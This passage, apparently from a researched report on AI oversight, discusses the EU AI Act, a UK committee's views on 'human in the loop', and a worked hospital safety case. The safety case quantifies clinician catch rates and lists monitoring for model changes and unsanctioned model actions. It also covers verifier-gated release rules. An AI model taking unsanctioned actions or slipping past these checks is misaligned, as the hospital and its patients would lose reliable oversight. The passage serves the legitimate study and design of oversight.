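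None of these three articles requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A provider could declare that a system is 95% accurate, and a deployer could assign a trained reviewer with an override button, without either knowing whether the final error rate is 0.5% or 5%. For some kinds of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, Article 14 does require two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. But it sets no target for how many false matches they should reject, and two reviewers often miss the same errors.

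Awareness of automation bias is also a modest goal. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The experiment on coding agents supports this concern, since programmers left most of the silent defects unfixed even though they were warned that the tests were incomplete.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. A system that conforms to these standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. Only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October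 2026, so the others could still include tests of human checking.

In September, Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI Bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). It reasoned that a person who reviews an automated decision should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

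That test is hard to meet. The nurses who followed misleading predictions were informed, in that they had each patient's data, but many of their judgements were not independent. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. He cites Green, who reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight and argued that such policies often assume abilities people do not reliably have, and may give false reassurance about a flawed system.

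The committee also criticised powerful AI developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, which are often less able to identify risks. Separate claims would make this harder, because a developer that certified the wrong error rate could not blame the customer's reviewers for it. But the committee's proposals are not law, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

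### A worked safety case

A hypothetical set of results for the hospital shows how the separate claims fit together. Experts score 600 unedited drafts and find significant errors in 18 of them, or 3%. Clinicians correct 174 of 200 seeded errors, or 87%, leaving 13% uncorrected. If they add no errors, the best estimate of the workflow error rate is 3% × 13%, or about 0.4%.

The hospital may have been lucky with either sample, so its safety case should rest on limits that allow for bad luck. An ordinary 95% confidence interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which makes each end a 97.5% bound. The upper bound for the model's error rate, e, is 4.7% and the lower bound for the catch rate, c, is 81.6%. Both satisfy the claims in the chart, so

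W ≤ 0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 1%

Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident in the 1% limit. With two 95% bounds, it could have been only 90% confident.

The 95% confidence level accounts for sampling error but not for flaws in the test design. If the seeded errors were easier to spot than natural ones and the true catch rate were 70%, the workflow error rate could be as high as 1.5%. Testing with more of the same seeded errors would not reveal this problem.

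*Introduced errors.* The hospital next tests its assumption that clinicians add no errors. It gives them 1,000 drafts that experts have confirmed as correct, and they make three of them wrong. There are now three bounds to combine, so each needs about 98.3% confidence to keep the total at 95%. The limits of 5% and 80% still hold at this stricter level. The upper bound for the introduced error rate, h, is just under 1%, which gives

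W ≤ 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 1.95%

The main claim of 1% has failed, although clinicians spoiled only three letters in 1,000. The hospital could try to find out why they did so, or test additional correct drafts in the hope of a tighter bound. Suppose it instead accepts a limit of 2% for errors of this kind, most of which do little harm.

*Severe errors.* Errors that could seriously injure someone, such as a tenfold dose, need a separate limit in addition to the limit on the average. The hospital wants at most one letter in 1,000 (0.1%) to contain one. Three of the 600 drafts (0.5%) contained such an error, and clinicians corrected 36 of the 40 seeded errors of this kind (90%). The best estimate of the share of letters that still contain one after correction is therefore 0.5% × 10% = 0.05%, half the limit.

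But three errors and 40 tests are too few to prove it. At the 97.5% bounds, the model could make severe errors in about 1.5% of drafts and clinicians could catch only 77% of them, so the rate of severe errors in finished letters could be 1.5% × 23%, or about 0.35%. That is too high to support the claim, even if the workload stays the same and clinicians never introduce severe errors themselves. At the same underlying rates, the hospital would need to score about 6,000 drafts and seed about 300 severe errors to prove the claim. It would probably be cheaper to copy doses directly from the prescribing system, so that the model never writes them.

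Clinicians checked no more than 40 letters a day during the tests. If the hospital doubles that number, the evidence about the model still holds, but the evidence for the catch rate no longer applies. The overall error limit of 2% also leaves almost no room for a decline, because it requires a catch rate of at least 79%. If the catch rate fell to 60%, the error rate could be as high as 2.95%.

The hospital could test the catch rate at 80 letters a day before making the change. If the rate were too low, the hospital would know that it needed more reviewers or a better model, and could calculate how many more or how much better. A test of finished letters alone would have shown only that too many errors remained.

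### When the certificate lapses

A safety case should list the changes that invalidate it, together with the monitoring that would reveal each one. For the letters, the list might be as follows:

| Change that voids a claim | How the hospital would find out |
|---|---|
| A new model version, prompt or tool | The vendor has to announce changes, and the software records the version used for each draft |
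| Different cases, such as a children's clinic | A monthly count of letters by clinic and language |
| More model errors without any announced change | Experts score a random sample of unedited drafts |
| More than 40 letters per clinician per day | A daily count, and the time spent on each letter |
| New or less experienced reviewers | Staff records, and seeded errors for new reviewers before they work alone |
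| A falling catch rate | Seeded errors every month |
| Clinicians spoiling more letters | Drafts known to be correct, mixed in with the seeded errors |
| An unsanctioned action by the model | A search of the model's logs, whether or not anyone came to harm |

Some of these should void the certificate immediately. If the vendor replaces the model, the hospital has no evidence about the new one until someone tests it. Others are a matter of degree, and the hospital needs to decide in advance how bad a result must be before it acts.

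Suppose the hospital seeds 20 errors a month and investigates whenever clinicians catch 14 or fewer. If the true catch rate stays at 87%, this rule will raise a false alarm in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the rate falls to 60%, the rule will detect the fall in 87% of months. A fall to 75% would break the 2% limit but trigger an investigation in only 38% of months, giving the hospital about a three-in-four chance of noticing within three months. If that is too slow, the hospital needs to seed more errors or build a larger margin into the original safety case.

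The safety case should also include the hospital's response to an alarm. The hospital might send half of each clinician's letters to a colleague until it finds the cause, or go back to writing letters by hand. Letters written by hand also contain errors, so the hospital should measure those errors too before treating handwritten letters as the safe option.

### Letting some outputs skip review

After a good year, the hospital may want to send routine letters without a clinician's check. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives a method for proving that an organisation can do this within a chosen error limit. One AI (the *generator*) writes an answer and another (the *verifier*) scores it. If the score is high enough, the answer goes out without human review. If not, the generator tries again, and a human expert takes over after a fixed number of failed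 attempts. A release rule consists of a passing score and a maximum number of attempts.

Cho and Sun show that raising the passing score can only reduce the share of answers released, and that the error rate among those answers may go up or down. It may go up if, for example, the verifier gives its highest scores to answers that use the wrong year's figures. Allowing more attempts increases the share released, but the additional answers may be worse.

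The organisation therefore has to test each rule on the answers it would actually release:

1. It chooses several passing scores and a maximum number of attempts, and assigns each pilot task to one of the scores at random.
2. It runs the workflow on the task until an answer passes or the attempts run out.
3. An expert judges the first answer that passes.
4. For each rule, the organisation calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. It approves the rule only if that probability is very small.
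5. It uses the approved rule that releases the most answers. If no rule qualifies, people continue to handle every task.

Step 4 has to allow for the number of rules, because some will look good by chance. Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that at most 2% of unreviewed letters contain a significant error. If it tested only one rule, 149 released letters without a significant error would be enough. Five passing scores and up to five attempts give 25 rules, and Cho and Sun's method would then need at most 283 such letters for a rule that allows all five attempts. If letters pass equally often at each of the five scores, collecting 283 for one score would take about 1,400 expert judgements.

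Real letters will include some errors, which makes the proof harder. The number of expert judgements needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Cho and Sun prove that no other method can avoid this dependence, however many extra times it runs the AI. Extra runs show how often answers pass the verifier, but only an expert can judge whether those answers should have passed.

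In the case study, the tasks were questions about financial reports and the error limit was 5%. As expert judgements accumulated, the share of answers that could go out unreviewed rose from 2.5% to 24.2% on average, which still left about three-quarters for people to review. About 1.2% of the unreviewed answers were wrong. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high verifier scores either exceeded the error limit or released at most 1.3% of answers without review.

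The guarantee holds only if the generator and the verifier stay the same and new tasks resemble the pilot ones, so the hospital would have to add these conditions to its list. The guarantee also depends on the experts' judgements, which define what counts as an error. If experts who see the AI's letter miss a fifth of its errors, an apparent limit of 2% is really 2.5%. Having them check the letter against the recording would help, as it does when scoring drafts.

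The letters left for clinicians will probably be harder than before, because the easy ones no longer reach them. The hospital would need to measure the clinicians' catch rate again on the new mix. It should also keep sending a random sample of the passing letters to experts.

The guarantee also applies to the average letter, so it does not replace the separate limit on severe errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one unreviewed letter in 1,000 contains a severe error, the hospital would need to check about 3,000 letters and find no severe errors, even if it tested only one rule. Until it has that evidence, it could limit unreviewed release to letters that contain no diagnosis, dose or urgent instruction, such as confirmations of routine appointments.
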